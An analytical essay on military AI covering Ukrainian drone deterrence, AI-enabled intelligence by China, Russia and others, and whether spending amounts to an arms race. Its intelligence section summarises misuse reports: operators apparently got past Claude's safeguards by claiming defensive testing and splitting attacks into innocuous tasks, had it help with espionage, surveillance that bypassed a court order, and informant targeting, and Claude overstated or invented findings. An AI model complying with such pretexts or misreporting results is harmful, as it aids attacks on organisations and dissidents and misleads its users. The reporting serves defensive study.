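Russia would also know what it faced. Governments usually struggle to deter rivals with software those rivals cannot see, but Russian troops have fought these drones for years and taken many of them apart. Russia would have reason to believe a threat of punishment, because Ukrainian long-range drones already hit refineries more than 1,000 kilometres inside the country. One type, the Lyutyi, is reportedly responsible for up to 80 per cent of successful refinery attacks, although its operators mostly steer the final approach by hand.

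However, Russia has kept attacking under these conditions. Its leaders have accepted enormous losses for small gains, which suggests that they value the prize, *V*, very highly or believe that Ukraine will give way first. A lower *p* deters such a government less than it would deter others. But a ceasefire would give Moscow a quiet alternative to fighting, which it lacks now. If sanctions eased and trade recovered, the value of not attacking, *S*, would rise, and the same drones might then be enough to deter an attack.

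A long ceasefire would also erode Ukraine's advantage. Its models stay accurate because new combat footage arrives every day, and that supply would stop. Russia could meanwhile change how its vehicles look, build the weapons it plans for 2027 and study the drones it has captured. Ukraine would need exercises, surveillance flights and test ranges with captured Russian equipment to keep its software current, though none of these would train its models as well as combat does.

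Front-line drones would not stop Russia from resuming its bombardment of Kyiv. Ukraine's deterrent would also depend partly on foreign suppliers. China bans the sale of key drone and electronic components to Ukraine, and the Hornet is an American product. A single supplier can disrupt an army's operations, as SpaceX did in February when it cut off Russia's terminals and the Russian army had to spend months finding another way to fly its drones.

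## AI-enabled intelligence advantages and the prospect of an authoritarian bloc

An AI-enabled intelligence advantage means knowing more than a rival, or knowing it sooner, because AI collects, sorts or interprets information better. Some claim that authoritarian states could gain a lasting advantage of this kind. Such an advantage affects deterrence, because an attacker estimates its chance of success (*p* in the earlier formula) largely from intelligence.

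### From a stolen file to a decision

Information has to pass through several stages before it changes what a government does. An agency must gain access to it, sort it from everything else it has collected, work out what it means and forecast what may happen next. Someone must then present the result to a leader, and the leader must believe it.

Access to information may come from a spy, a satellite, an intercepted call or a break-in to a computer network. AI can speed up break-ins and also get more out of public information. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), an operator linked to Iran used Claude to track American warships from public sources. The material included names from the captions of military photographs, the identifiers that ships and aircraft broadcast, and scripts for searching commercial satellite images.

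AI probably saves the most labour in sorting, but it can create a backlog of its own. Suppose an agency holds 10 million intercepted messages, of which 100 matter. A model that catches 90 per cent of the important messages and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest will give analysts 90 important messages and about 100,000 unimportant ones. If it wrongly flags only one in 10,000, the number of unimportant messages falls to about 1,000, which a small team could read in a day or two. The agency will struggle to learn the model's error rate, because it doesn't know in advance which messages matter.

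Interpreting information means connecting separate pieces of it and judging how reliable they are. A Chinese writer of defence intelligence reports used Claude to work out which device powered an American microwave weapon for stopping drone swarms, and which company supplied the device. The writer gave each candidate a probability, revised the probabilities repeatedly, and ranked the public sources by credibility.

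AI can already forecast some events well. Pruet and colleagues reported in February that it matched the accuracy of experts, and in September AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, according to AFP (October 2026). Contest questions concern events that anyone can later check, but an intelligence agency most wants to know what a few people have decided in private. Pruet and colleagues call such facts "social secrets", and suggest that a very good model might be able to approximate, without any spying, what ministers said in private. Technological secrets differ because a clever enough outsider can rediscover them, as with public-key cryptography, which GCHQ discovered and kept private for years before the method appeared in the open literature.

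Gains at one stage of intelligence work can be lost at a later one. Suppose that 1,000 facts would each change a government's decision if its leader knew and believed them. Its intelligence agency obtains 200 of them and, without AI, finds 10 per cent of those in its files. It interprets half of what it finds correctly, and the leader believes half of what it interprets correctly. If AI raised the share it finds to 80 per cent, the agency would find 140 more facts, but the leader would believe only 35 more.

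| | Obtained | Found in the files | Interpreted correctly | Believed by the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 200 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| AI sorts the files | 200 | 160 | 80 | 40 |
| AI sorts the files, but the leader believes one report in ten | 200 | 160 | 80 | 8 |

The figures are only illustrative, but they show that an agency with excellent software and a leader who won't listen may end up little better informed than an agency without the software whose leader does listen.

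### The feared outcome

Many Western officials and companies fear that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea will use capable AI models to analyze everything they have intercepted, stolen or bought, and will come to know far more about democratic governments than those governments know about them. For this to happen, AI must make mass-collected data usable, and authoritarian states must face fewer limits on collection than democracies and share what they learn. Their advantage must also last, and democracies must be unable to offset it.

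Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a version of the argument about China alone. It considers what would have happened if a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into an attack by itself. In that scenario, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first use of the model and could have pushed further into critical American infrastructure. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and supports tighter controls on the chips they need, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. Some of the national security experts Pruet and colleagues interviewed had related fears about authoritarian governments using AI without democratic accountability.

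### What Chinese and Russian operators have done with AI

Nearly all the public evidence on how hackers use AI comes from American companies describing misuse of their own products. These companies can read the hackers' prompts, which outsiders cannot. But they see little of what hackers do with other models, and they choose which cases to publish.

In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI reported that hacking groups linked to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea were using chatbots mainly for research, translation and help with code. A group that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025, and attributes to the Chinese state, used AI much more extensively. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into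 a handful.

A person began each attack by entering a target and telling Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. The group's software then divided the attack into small jobs that looked harmless on their own and gave them to many copies of the model. The copies mapped the network, found flaws and wrote code to exploit them. After a person approved the next step, the copies broke in, collected passwords and tried them on other systems.

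At one technology company, Claude also searched the databases, picked out proprietary information and graded it by intelligence value. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, the model works for two to six hours, then a person spends 5 to 20 minutes reading the results and approving what to take. At 20 minutes each, one person could review the results from 24 databases in an eight-hour day. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

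However, Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its claims. An agency that skipped these checks would end up with false information in its files.

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a group of Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha, that targeted about 50 organisations. Two of the operators were undergraduates. The group set up a loop in which AI agents took apart security products' software, guessed where the flaws were, wrote code to exploit them and tested it on laboratory copies. One such workflow produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. Thirteen other agents gathered material on a schedule from websites, including American military and contracting sites, and a linked program summarised and scored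 it in the style of an intelligence report. The group's hands-on intrusions concentrated on victims inside China, although Anthropic also found that it had retrieved citizens' records from a government agency in South-East Asia.

In the best-documented Russian case, a group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It used AI to choose and register internet domains, send phishing emails, run commands on victims' machines and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Anthropic thinks the group is Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

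AI also helped the Russians to stay hidden. Normally, when a security company finds a piece of malware and teaches its products to recognise it, the hackers have to spend time building a replacement. The Russians had AI agents check whether security products had detected their tools. If a tool had been detected, the agents rewrote and rebuilt it until no product recognised it. Defenders can still catch such a group by its behaviour, but recognising its files is no longer enough.

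Much of this espionage served the drone war. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out how the system was built. Encryption protects the targeting software on many captured drones, so stealing the code from a manufacturer may be easier than recovering it from a wreck. The group also took over companies that run hotel wifi to reach guests connected with Ukraine, a method Microsoft described in July 2026. It hijacked the WhatsApp accounts of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials and turned off read receipts so they wouldn't notice.

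Human operators chose the targets and refined the workflows. Anthropic found the same division of labour in most of its cases, whether the operators were spies or criminals. It warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because people directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

Google has seen similar activity. In February 2026 its Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks hackers, called language models "essential tools" for government-backed groups in research, targeting and phishing. By May, according to Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a North Korean group had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test code that exploits them. A suspected Chinese group had used AI agents against a Japanese technology firm, with a separate memory system to store the agents' findings. Suspected Russian hackers used AI more modestly, to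 pad malware aimed at Ukrainian organisations with harmless code. One program checked the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times to look like ordinary administration.

The automation of cyberattacks advanced quickly over the autumn. In September, Google reported that it had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system on real targets, and that two Chinese espionage groups were still experimenting (Help Net Security, *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks*, 2026). By 16 November, Google had identified a framework that found and exploited flaws without a person directing each step. *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (Khaama Press, 2026), which reports the finding, does not link the framework to any state.

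These cases are good evidence that AI reduces the effort needed to access and sort information. They are weaker evidence that it helps governments make better decisions, since the companies generally cannot see what happens to the information after it leaves their systems. Simpler tools can also sort information. Chinese hackers who ran AI models on networks they had broken into also used ordinary email rules to forward selected messages to themselves, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*. Some of those intrusions went unnoticed for more than a year.

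### Whether authoritarian states collect with fewer limits

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, and the country has no independent court or parliament that can effectively refuse the security services. In democracies, warrants, oversight committees and a press that publishes leaks limit what intelligence agencies can do.

Legal safeguards on surveillance can easily be removed in software. In Mali, which is not one of the four states usually counted in the bloc, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. Malian law requires a court order for some of the records, but at the consultant's request, the feature that writes a dossier on any phone number was changed so that it no longer required one.

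Democracies and autocracies differ less in foreign intelligence than in domestic surveillance. American law protects people in the United States much more strongly than foreigners abroad. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed the National Security Agency (NSA) collecting communications on an enormous scale, and American agencies also buy personal data from commercial brokers. In October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of hacking the centre that keeps China's official time.

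Authoritarian states also direct much of their intelligence effort at their own critics. In nearly all the surveillance cases Anthropic describes, state-aligned organisations were watching diaspora and dissident communities that their governments have long targeted. One Chinese operator used Claude to do the work of a team of analysts, writing files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, Falun Gong and the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan. Each file had a place for the person's exploitable weaknesses. An Iranian unit analysed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition accounts. This work may help the governments stay in power, but they learn little from it about American or European military plans.

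In one case, though, a state's control over its own population gave an operator an advantage abroad that a democracy would find hard to match. A Chinese operator who spoke no Arabic used Claude to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters who had joined the Syrian army. Claude used conversations from more than 100 WhatsApp groups to profile people who were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. It drafted messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they came in and, in the role of an Arabic-speaking expert, checked the deception for mistakes. The operator also noted which targets had relatives in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live. Only a state that controls those relatives can use them as leverage. Claude refused some of the operator's other requests, including help with covert interrogation.

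Anthropic has low confidence that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security, and it did not report whether anyone agreed to become an informant. The case still shows that having fewer limits matters most when an agency combines the intelligence it collects abroad with its power over people at home.

### Whether the four states form a bloc

An intelligence bloc would be a group of states that routinely share what they learn. The Five Eyes alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand is the obvious standard. It grew out of a 1946 agreement between the United States and Britain to exchange intercepted foreign communications without restriction, unless one side asked to exclude something. The partners divide up the world to avoid duplication, use compatible classification rules and post staff to one another's agencies. They also have disputes. The United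 States reduced the intelligence it gave New Zealand in the 1980s after New Zealand refused visits by nuclear-armed ships.

China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have no publicly known equivalent, but they have a growing number of bilateral deals. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Richard Fontaine of CNAS have called the four an "axis of upheaval".

| What one state gives another | Example | What it suggests |
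|---|---|---|
| Weapons designs | Russia's Geran drone began as the Iranian Shahed | Close military cooperation, useful to both |
| Troops and shells | North Korean soldiers fought for Russia in its Kursk region from late 2024 | An alliance, backed by a treaty |
| Satellite images | In 2023 the US Treasury sanctioned a Chinese company, Spacety, for supplying radar images of Ukraine to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force | Intelligence help, perhaps commercial |
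| Components | Chinese parts support Russian drone production | Trade on which Russia depends |
| Training | Leaked contracts that the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, analysed in 2025 show Russia agreeing to equip and train a Chinese airborne battalion | Military know-how for sale |

Satellite images come closest to the feared outcome because they are intelligence rather than equipment. Beijing denies giving Russia military support, and a company can sell images without a government order, but the buyer gains the same information either way.

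Russia's purchases also show how commercial its relationship with China can be. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to find middlemen in mainland China and Hong Kong. The manager wanted goods that European sanctions kept Russia from buying directly, including German-made magnetic sensors, and sought thousands of solar wafers for use in space from a Chinese supplier. Claude drafted emails that disguised the final customer and calculated how much each middleman would add to the price. If Beijing were a reliable ally, a Russian arms buyer would have little need to hide its identity from Chinese suppliers.

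AI models are even easier to share. A Russian agency could use one of DeepSeek's public models without any agreement with China, so its use of one would be poor evidence of an alliance. At the start of 2025, Vladimir Putin ordered his government and Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, to work with China on AI, but published models make such cooperation less necessary.

Combat data would be much better evidence. If Russia gave China its archive of drone footage and strike results, and what it has learned about Western weapons, Chinese planners would know much more about how an attack on Taiwan might go. Russia has good reason to demand a lot in return for this data, since it has few other advantages over its richer neighbour.

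#### Distrust, dependence and different aims

China, Russia, Iran and North Korea spy on one another. Democracies also spy on their allies, but they seldom need to steal missile designs from them. In 2019 the British and American signals agencies announced that a Russian group known as Turla had taken over Iranian hackers' tools and servers and used them for its own espionage. North Korean hackers broke into NPO Mashinostroyeniya, a Russian missile manufacturer, in 2021 and 2022, according to the security company SentinelOne. In 2025 *The New York Times* reported on an internal Russian security service document that called China "the enemy" and warned that Chinese agents were recruiting Russian scientists.

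Intelligence sharing needs more trust than trade does because it reveals more about the supplier's capabilities. A state that shares a decoded telegram reveals that it can read the code, and the recipient might pass this on or let it leak. Each state must also worry that its partner will use any shared database to spy on it. Anthropic found no connection between the Russian, Chinese and criminal hacking operations described in its September report, though a company monitoring its own product would probably miss an exchange between two intelligence services.

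Russia depends on China much more than China depends on Russia. China is Russia's largest trading partner, while Russia accounted for only about 4 per cent of China's trade in 2024. China can give Russia enough help to keep fighting while withholding anything that might bring sanctions on Chinese banks. Iran and North Korea have less to offer China, though North Korea gained a lot from Russia's need for soldiers and ammunition.

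Their aims differ as well. China sells far more to the United States and Europe than to Russia and has more to lose from a breakdown in trade. A Gulf crisis that raises the price of Russian oil hurts China, which imports much of its oil from the Gulf. Russia and North Korea promised in 2024 to help each other if attacked. The treaty that Russia and Iran signed in January 2025 contains no such promise, so it did not oblige Moscow to defend Iran when the United States attacked in 2026.

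The word "bloc" therefore exaggerates what the four states have built so far. But a looser arrangement could still do harm. China can give Russia images of Ukrainian bases without joining a common database, and Russia can sell China a study of how Patriot missile batteries behave without trusting it in general. Analysts would do better to ask what one state gave another, and on what terms, than to assume that all four know whatever one of them knows.

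### Leaders who don't hear bad news

Many who doubt that AI-enabled intelligence would strengthen an authoritarian bloc argue that autocracies waste good intelligence. Subordinates who depend on a leader's favour have reason to report what the leader wants to hear, and the leader cannot tell loyalty from flattery. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called the leader's side of this problem the dictator's dilemma, since people tell rulers less the more they fear them.

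The standard example is Joseph Stalin, who received repeated warnings in 1941 that Germany was about to invade the Soviet Union and dismissed them as provocations. In February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine with too few troops to overcome serious resistance, apparently because Putin expected Ukraine to collapse. American officials said the following month that Putin's advisers were afraid to tell him how badly the war was going. Putin's false announcement about Sviatohirsk in September 2026 suggests that the problem persists.

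Democracies also make serious intelligence mistakes. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly to remove weapons of mass destruction that did not exist. American intelligence agencies correctly predicted the 2022 invasion of Ukraine but wrongly expected Kyiv to fall quickly. Democratic leaders may ignore a warning or pressure analysts, but a journalist, an opposition politician or a successor can usually expose the mistake later. An autocrat can keep a mistake secret, and so repeat it, for much longer.

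Fear of punishment distorts reports on whether an invasion will succeed much more than reports on how a weapon works. Stalin ignored warnings of a German invasion in 1941, but he had no reason to punish the spies who stole the design of the American atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949. Likewise, a Russian officer doesn't risk his career by handing over the code of a Ukrainian drone, and a Chinese general will probably welcome the name of the company that supplies an American microwave weapon.

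In principle, AI could let an autocrat bypass subordinates who distort information out of fear, by querying a model that has processed the raw reports. The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace have argued that AI is more likely to make the problem worse, because an authoritarian state's data already contain its officials' distortions and a model trained on them would repeat them and make them seem objective.

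The prompts that Anthropic found in Chinese government work support the second view. One local state security bureau wrote a manual instructing Claude to act as an analyst serving the state, and its reports labelled major human rights organisations as hostile forces. Another operator told the model to adopt "China's standpoint". A third had it put quotation marks around "human rights violations" and score foreign news by political sensitivity. These instructions built the official line into reports before any senior official read them, so the leadership could learn what foreigners were writing but was less likely to learn when they were right.

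The Chinese report on the microwave weapon, by contrast, used probabilities, ranked sources and methods borrowed from Western agencies, and it also went to senior leaders. China's intelligence services may therefore become very good at technical questions while remaining poor at political ones. That would be dangerous in a dispute over Taiwan, because leaders would know exactly where the radar sites were but might still misjudge whether the Taiwanese would fight.

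### The American side, and how long a lead would last

Democracies can use the same tools. In June 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the NSA was using Claude Mythos for offensive cyber operations, and that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers there to adapt the model and support its use. According to Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking*, Anthropic had withheld Mythos from general release because it could find and exploit software flaws. The Pentagon's ban on Claude did not cover the NSA's use of the model.

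The headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* ends with the words "against China and Iran", but the article states only that Mythos could be used to break into networks there. The article does not name a foreign network on which the NSA has tested or used the model, or describe which actions a person had to approve. It is also unclear whether Anthropic's engineers take part in live operations.

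American agencies have also tested Mythos on their own networks. It found flaws in classified systems during a red-team exercise, according to a US official cited by Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*. A rival with a similar model might have found the same flaws, and the test gave Washington a chance to repair them first. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month with Mythos than in all of 2025. These results are what one would expect from Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument about heavy investment. But many hospitals, ministries and small companies in Europe and Asia still run old software that nobody is searching for flaws.

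No government is likely to keep a lead in hacking software for long. Semafor put the best downloadable models less than a year behind the leading ones, and the research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months. Public attack frameworks such as PentAGI already give anyone much of what the Chinese group built for itself in 2025, and the Changsha students' case shows that operators now need little experience.

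Stolen data stay useful much longer than the software used to steal them. In 2015 the US government discovered that hackers, whom American officials linked to China, had taken background-check files on about 21.5 million people, including job applicants and their families. Few agencies could have read so many files closely at the time, but a language model can now compare them with later leaks, travel records and social media. Details such as birthplaces and relatives do not go out of date. The more than 300,000 identity records that the Russian group stole from a North African government may be similarly useful in ten years. A six-month lead in AI is long enough to steal a lot of data that will stay useful for decades.

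A government can change some defence secrets after they are stolen. It can replace passwords within hours and move radar units within days, but replacing a submarine or a spy takes years. An agency that discovers a theft quickly can therefore limit the damage, so undetected access, like the Chinese intrusions that lasted more than a year, is more worrying than a large theft that the victim notices.

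For now, the United States gains some intelligence when its rivals use American models. When a Russian spy asks Claude to analyse a stolen file, Anthropic can potentially see the target, the method and what the spy hopes to learn, and it has passed such information to the authorities. Chinese researchers gave Claude a description of a fire-control system meant to protect warships from torpedoes. Another Chinese military researcher used the model to build software that ranks radars and missile batteries for attack, and halfway through the project changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic linked that researcher to institutions including the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, and had a view of the project as it developed that few Western spies could have obtained.

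American companies may lose much of their evidence about how Chinese and Russian agencies use AI at about the time those agencies become better at using it. The researcher working on the Taiwan scenario also ran a model on an internal network, where Anthropic could not monitor it. As Chinese models approach the capability of American ones, Chinese agencies will have less reason to accept the risk of using Claude, and Russian agencies can download the Chinese models too.

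## Whether the competition is an arms race

People who say that military AI has started an arms race usually mean that the United States, China and Russia are arming against one another unusually fast, and that this makes war more likely. Either could be true without the other. Officials and journalists also use "arms race" for almost any contest over technology, while political scientists use it more narrowly.

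### What counts as an arms race

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed a strict definition of an arms race, which *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) applies to AI. The states must be rivals with roughly comparable forces, and their defence policies must depend heavily on each other. Their military spending must grow abnormally fast at the same time, and the growth must come from the rivalry rather than from domestic causes, such as a wish to keep shipyards open. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent, sometimes 20 or 25. Other scholars use different thresholds or none, but most look for unusually rapid growth. The standard examples are the British and German navies before 1914 and the American and Soviet nuclear forces in the Cold War.

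Armed forces also modernise in parallel without racing. Two armies may buy digital radios in the same decade because their old ones have worn out and digital radios have become cheap. By Wallace's definition, even a state that modernises with a particular rival in mind is not in an arms race if its spending grows at an ordinary pace.

A technology race, a contest to invent or adopt something useful across a whole economy, can matter more than an arms race in the long run. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany but rose only 7 per cent in Russia, and the early industrialisers turned their wealth into military power. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, compares AI to electricity and points out that nobody talks about an electricity arms race. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons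 for AI from nuclear history. Scholars tended to agree that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, but accepted that it could include one in military uses.

The security dilemma, which John Herz named in 1950, is a reason why states arm. Robert Jervis wrote in 1978 that much of what a state does to make itself safer makes others less safe. This can happen even when budgets are flat, since moving missiles closer to a border costs little but may frighten the neighbours. An arms race can also occur without a security dilemma if one side intends to attack, as when Britain rearmed in the late 1930s against a German government that wanted war.

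The political scientist Charles Glaser has pointed out that making a rival less safe can be sensible, since it may deter the rival. It does harm when the rival responds and both sides spend more for the same military balance, or for a more dangerous one. Jervis thought the security dilemma was worst when attacking was easier than defending and when offensive and defensive weapons looked alike. Recognition software has the second problem, because the same program can guide a drone to a landing craft or to the radar that watches for landing craft.

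### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician and Quaker who had served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, expressed the process in two equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' stocks of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which they change. The numbers k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, and a and b measure how strongly the cost of arms restrains each country. The terms g and h stand for grievances or ambitions that would lead each country to arm even if its rival had no weapons. The two stocks settle at fixed levels if ab > kl, meaning that the restraint from cost outweighs the reaction to the rival.

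Suppose a and b are 0.3, g and h are 10, and k and l are 0.2. The stocks are stable because ab (0.09) is greater than kl (0.04). If both countries hold x, each stock changes by 10 − 0.1x a year, and the change stops when x reaches 100. If k and l are 0.4 instead, kl is 0.16, and each stock grows by 10 + 0.1x a year indefinitely. Countries that start at 100 then reach about 121 after one year and 444 after ten. They grow by 21 per cent in the first year and by a little over 10 per cent a year in the long run, and both rates are within Wallace's range for an arms race.

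A smaller rise in k and l can greatly increase both countries' forces without setting off a race. At 0.25 both countries settle at 200 instead of 100, and at 0.29 they settle at 1,000. As they move from 100 to 200, they never grow by more than about 5 per cent a year. Two rivals could therefore double their forces in response to each other, and Wallace's test would still class their growth as normal.

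In the equations, each country reacts to the arms its rival really has. A government that cannot see its rival's software has to guess, and defence planners have reason to guess high, since they are more likely to be blamed for missing a threat than for exaggerating one. Suppose each side believes the other has twice the arms it really has. Each then behaves as if k were 0.4 instead of 0.2, and the stable case becomes the runaway one, although neither side has become more hostile. A fixed error does less harm: if each side always overestimated the other's arms by 20 units, both would settle at 140.

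Richardson's model omits a great deal. He said it described what people would do if they did not stop to think. It reduces each country's forces to one number, which doesn't show whether an increase came from a better algorithm or another tank. It has only two countries, although the Pentagon watches Iran and Ukraine as well as China. A country in the model always responds to a rival's buildup by adding arms, whereas a real one may give up, negotiate or buy a cheap countermeasure. Researchers who fitted such equations to Cold War budgets often found that a country's spending followed its own previous budget more closely than its rival's spending. The model also doesn't predict war.

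### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed they were losing a missile race to the Soviet Union, which in fact had few long-range missiles. In October 1957 the Soviets launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence thought the Soviets might have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles in the early 1960s. The highest estimates came from the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 campaign for president.

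By September 1961, satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, and the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was probably still too high. The earlier figure had been at least 20 times too large, a far bigger error than the doubling that sets off a race in Richardson's model.

The correction did not stop the American build-up, and Kennedy's administration settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet government already knew how few missiles it had, so it could easily have seen the build-up as a bid for superiority. Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly because his own force was weak. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

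American intelligence also made the opposite mistake in the 1960s, when it repeatedly underestimated how many missiles Moscow would build. So the missile gap does not prove that today's fears of Chinese AI are exaggerated, but it shows how a rival's boasts, a military service's interests and an election can all push an estimate in the same direction. Analysts eventually settled the missile gap question by counting launch pads in satellite images, but they cannot assess algorithms this way.

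### Scharre's argument and the American budget

Paul Scharre of CNAS argued in 2021 that there was no AI arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon, and because armed forces were spending far too little on it to count as one. Bloomberg Government had counted $5 billion of AI-related research in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, about 0.7 per cent of more than $700 billion. Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably met Wallace's other conditions for an arms race, since they have roughly comparable capabilities and closely linked defence policies. He also thought the competition was dangerous, partly because a belief in a race could lead armed forces to cut corners on testing.

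However, 0.7 per cent is a share of the budget, and Wallace's test concerns growth. A programme that doubled every year would pass the test long before it took up much of the budget. The Pentagon's requests for the last two fiscal years (October to September) allow a rough check of growth. The figures come from the Department of Defense's *Defense Budget Overview* (2025), the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) and, for defence against drones in 2026, DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026).

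| Billions of dollars | 2026 request | 2027 request | 2027 request without the special bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous and remotely operated systems | 13.4 | 54.0 | 14.8 |
| Defence against drones | 3.1 | 20.6 | 6.2 |
| AI and joint command networks | no comparable total | 58.5 | 12.5 |
| Whole department | 961.6 | 1,450.0 | 1,100.0 |

The Pentagon's request for autonomous systems quadrupled in a year. Most of the new drone money would go through the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, whose funding would rise from $225.9 million in 2026 to as much as $54.6 billion in 2027, according to DefenseScoop.

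Nearly all of this increase depends on a special $350 billion bill that the administration wants to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve some spending by a simple majority. The House has proposed only $60 billion, largely for munitions and the costs of current wars, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026). In early December President Trump wrote that the request "cannot be cut!", but the bill appeared to have no way forward, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*. Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Senate appropriators have put $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone weapons into the ordinary budget, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, compared with the $53.6 billion the special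 bill would have provided.

Without the special bill, the request for autonomous systems is about 10 per cent higher than the year before, which is on the edge of Wallace's range even before adjusting for inflation. Funding for counter-drone defence would still double. The comparison is imperfect because the 2026 request also relied on a special bill, which Congress did pass.

The budget categories are also a poor measure of AI spending. "Autonomous and remotely operated" systems include drones that a pilot steers throughout the flight. Of the $53.6 billion for drones, the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) allots only $4.5 billion to the software and controls that let machines work together, with $13.5 billion for logistics and $16.9 billion for buying the machines and encouraging industry to make more. Another $46 billion would build government-owned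 computing centres, which would presumably run office software as well as targeting models.

AI and joint command networks make up 4 per cent of the full American defence request for 2027, but only about 1 per cent if the special bill fails. In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre also put AI at roughly 1 per cent of the defence budget and described the contest as one over which military can adopt the technology. As far as American AI spending is concerned, his argument would hold if the bill failed but not if it passed.

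Wallace, however, measured total military spending, and by that standard the United States already looks more like it is racing. Its defence budget rose 17 per cent, from $861.9 billion in 2025 to $1,009.1 billion in 2026. Without the special bill, it would rise by another 9 per cent in 2027. Much of this money goes to ships, missile defence, munitions and barracks, so the growth is weak evidence about AI. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts its proposed budget at 3.22 per cent of American economic output, well below the Cold War average. The committee uses this comparison to argue for more spending, but it also shows that the burden is still modest by the standards of past races.

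### What China and Russia spend

Neither China nor Russia publishes a figure for its military AI spending. *The Escalating Global A.I. Arms Race*, an April 2026 New York Times article, reports that some researchers think China spends about as much as the United States, but it does not name them or give an amount. On Russia, it says only that the government has invested in drones and autonomy.

In 2021, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published one of the few detailed estimates for China. Using public procurement records from 2020, they estimated that the Chinese military spent between $1.6 billion and $2.7 billion a year on AI. That is a third to a half of Bloomberg Government's figure for the United States, but the two teams counted different things. Public records leave out secret contracts, and the estimate is now six years old.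 It also covers only one year, so it cannot show growth, which the arms race test requires.

Estimates of total military spending are better. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute calculated that China's rose by 7 per cent after inflation in 2024, to $314 billion, its thirtieth annual increase in a row. That growth was faster than Wallace's normal rate but slower than his racing rate. Spending stayed close to 1.7 per cent of the economy, which looks more like steady modernisation by a country getting richer than a sudden response to a rival. Russia's spending rose by 38 per cent, to $149 billion, but Russia was fighting a war.

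Counting weapons avoids some of the problems with budgets. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, expects Chinese manufacturers to make 8 to 15 million drones this year and cites Ukraine's forecast that it will make 10 million. The Pentagon plans for 300,000 by 2027. These numbers show who could arm quickly in a war, and China is clearly ahead, but its figure appears to cover the whole industry, which mostly makes drones for photographers, farmers and hobbyists.

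Ferguson, a technology investor and film-maker, has no doubt that an AI arms race is under way. He argues that the United States should have won its war with Iran but lost because it had not built enough AI-enabled drones. He thinks a superpower will need to invest on the scale of the Cold War nuclear programmes. But most of his essay argues for joining a race, and if he is right about how little Washington had done by early 2026, the United States was not racing until very recently.

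### Who is reacting to whom

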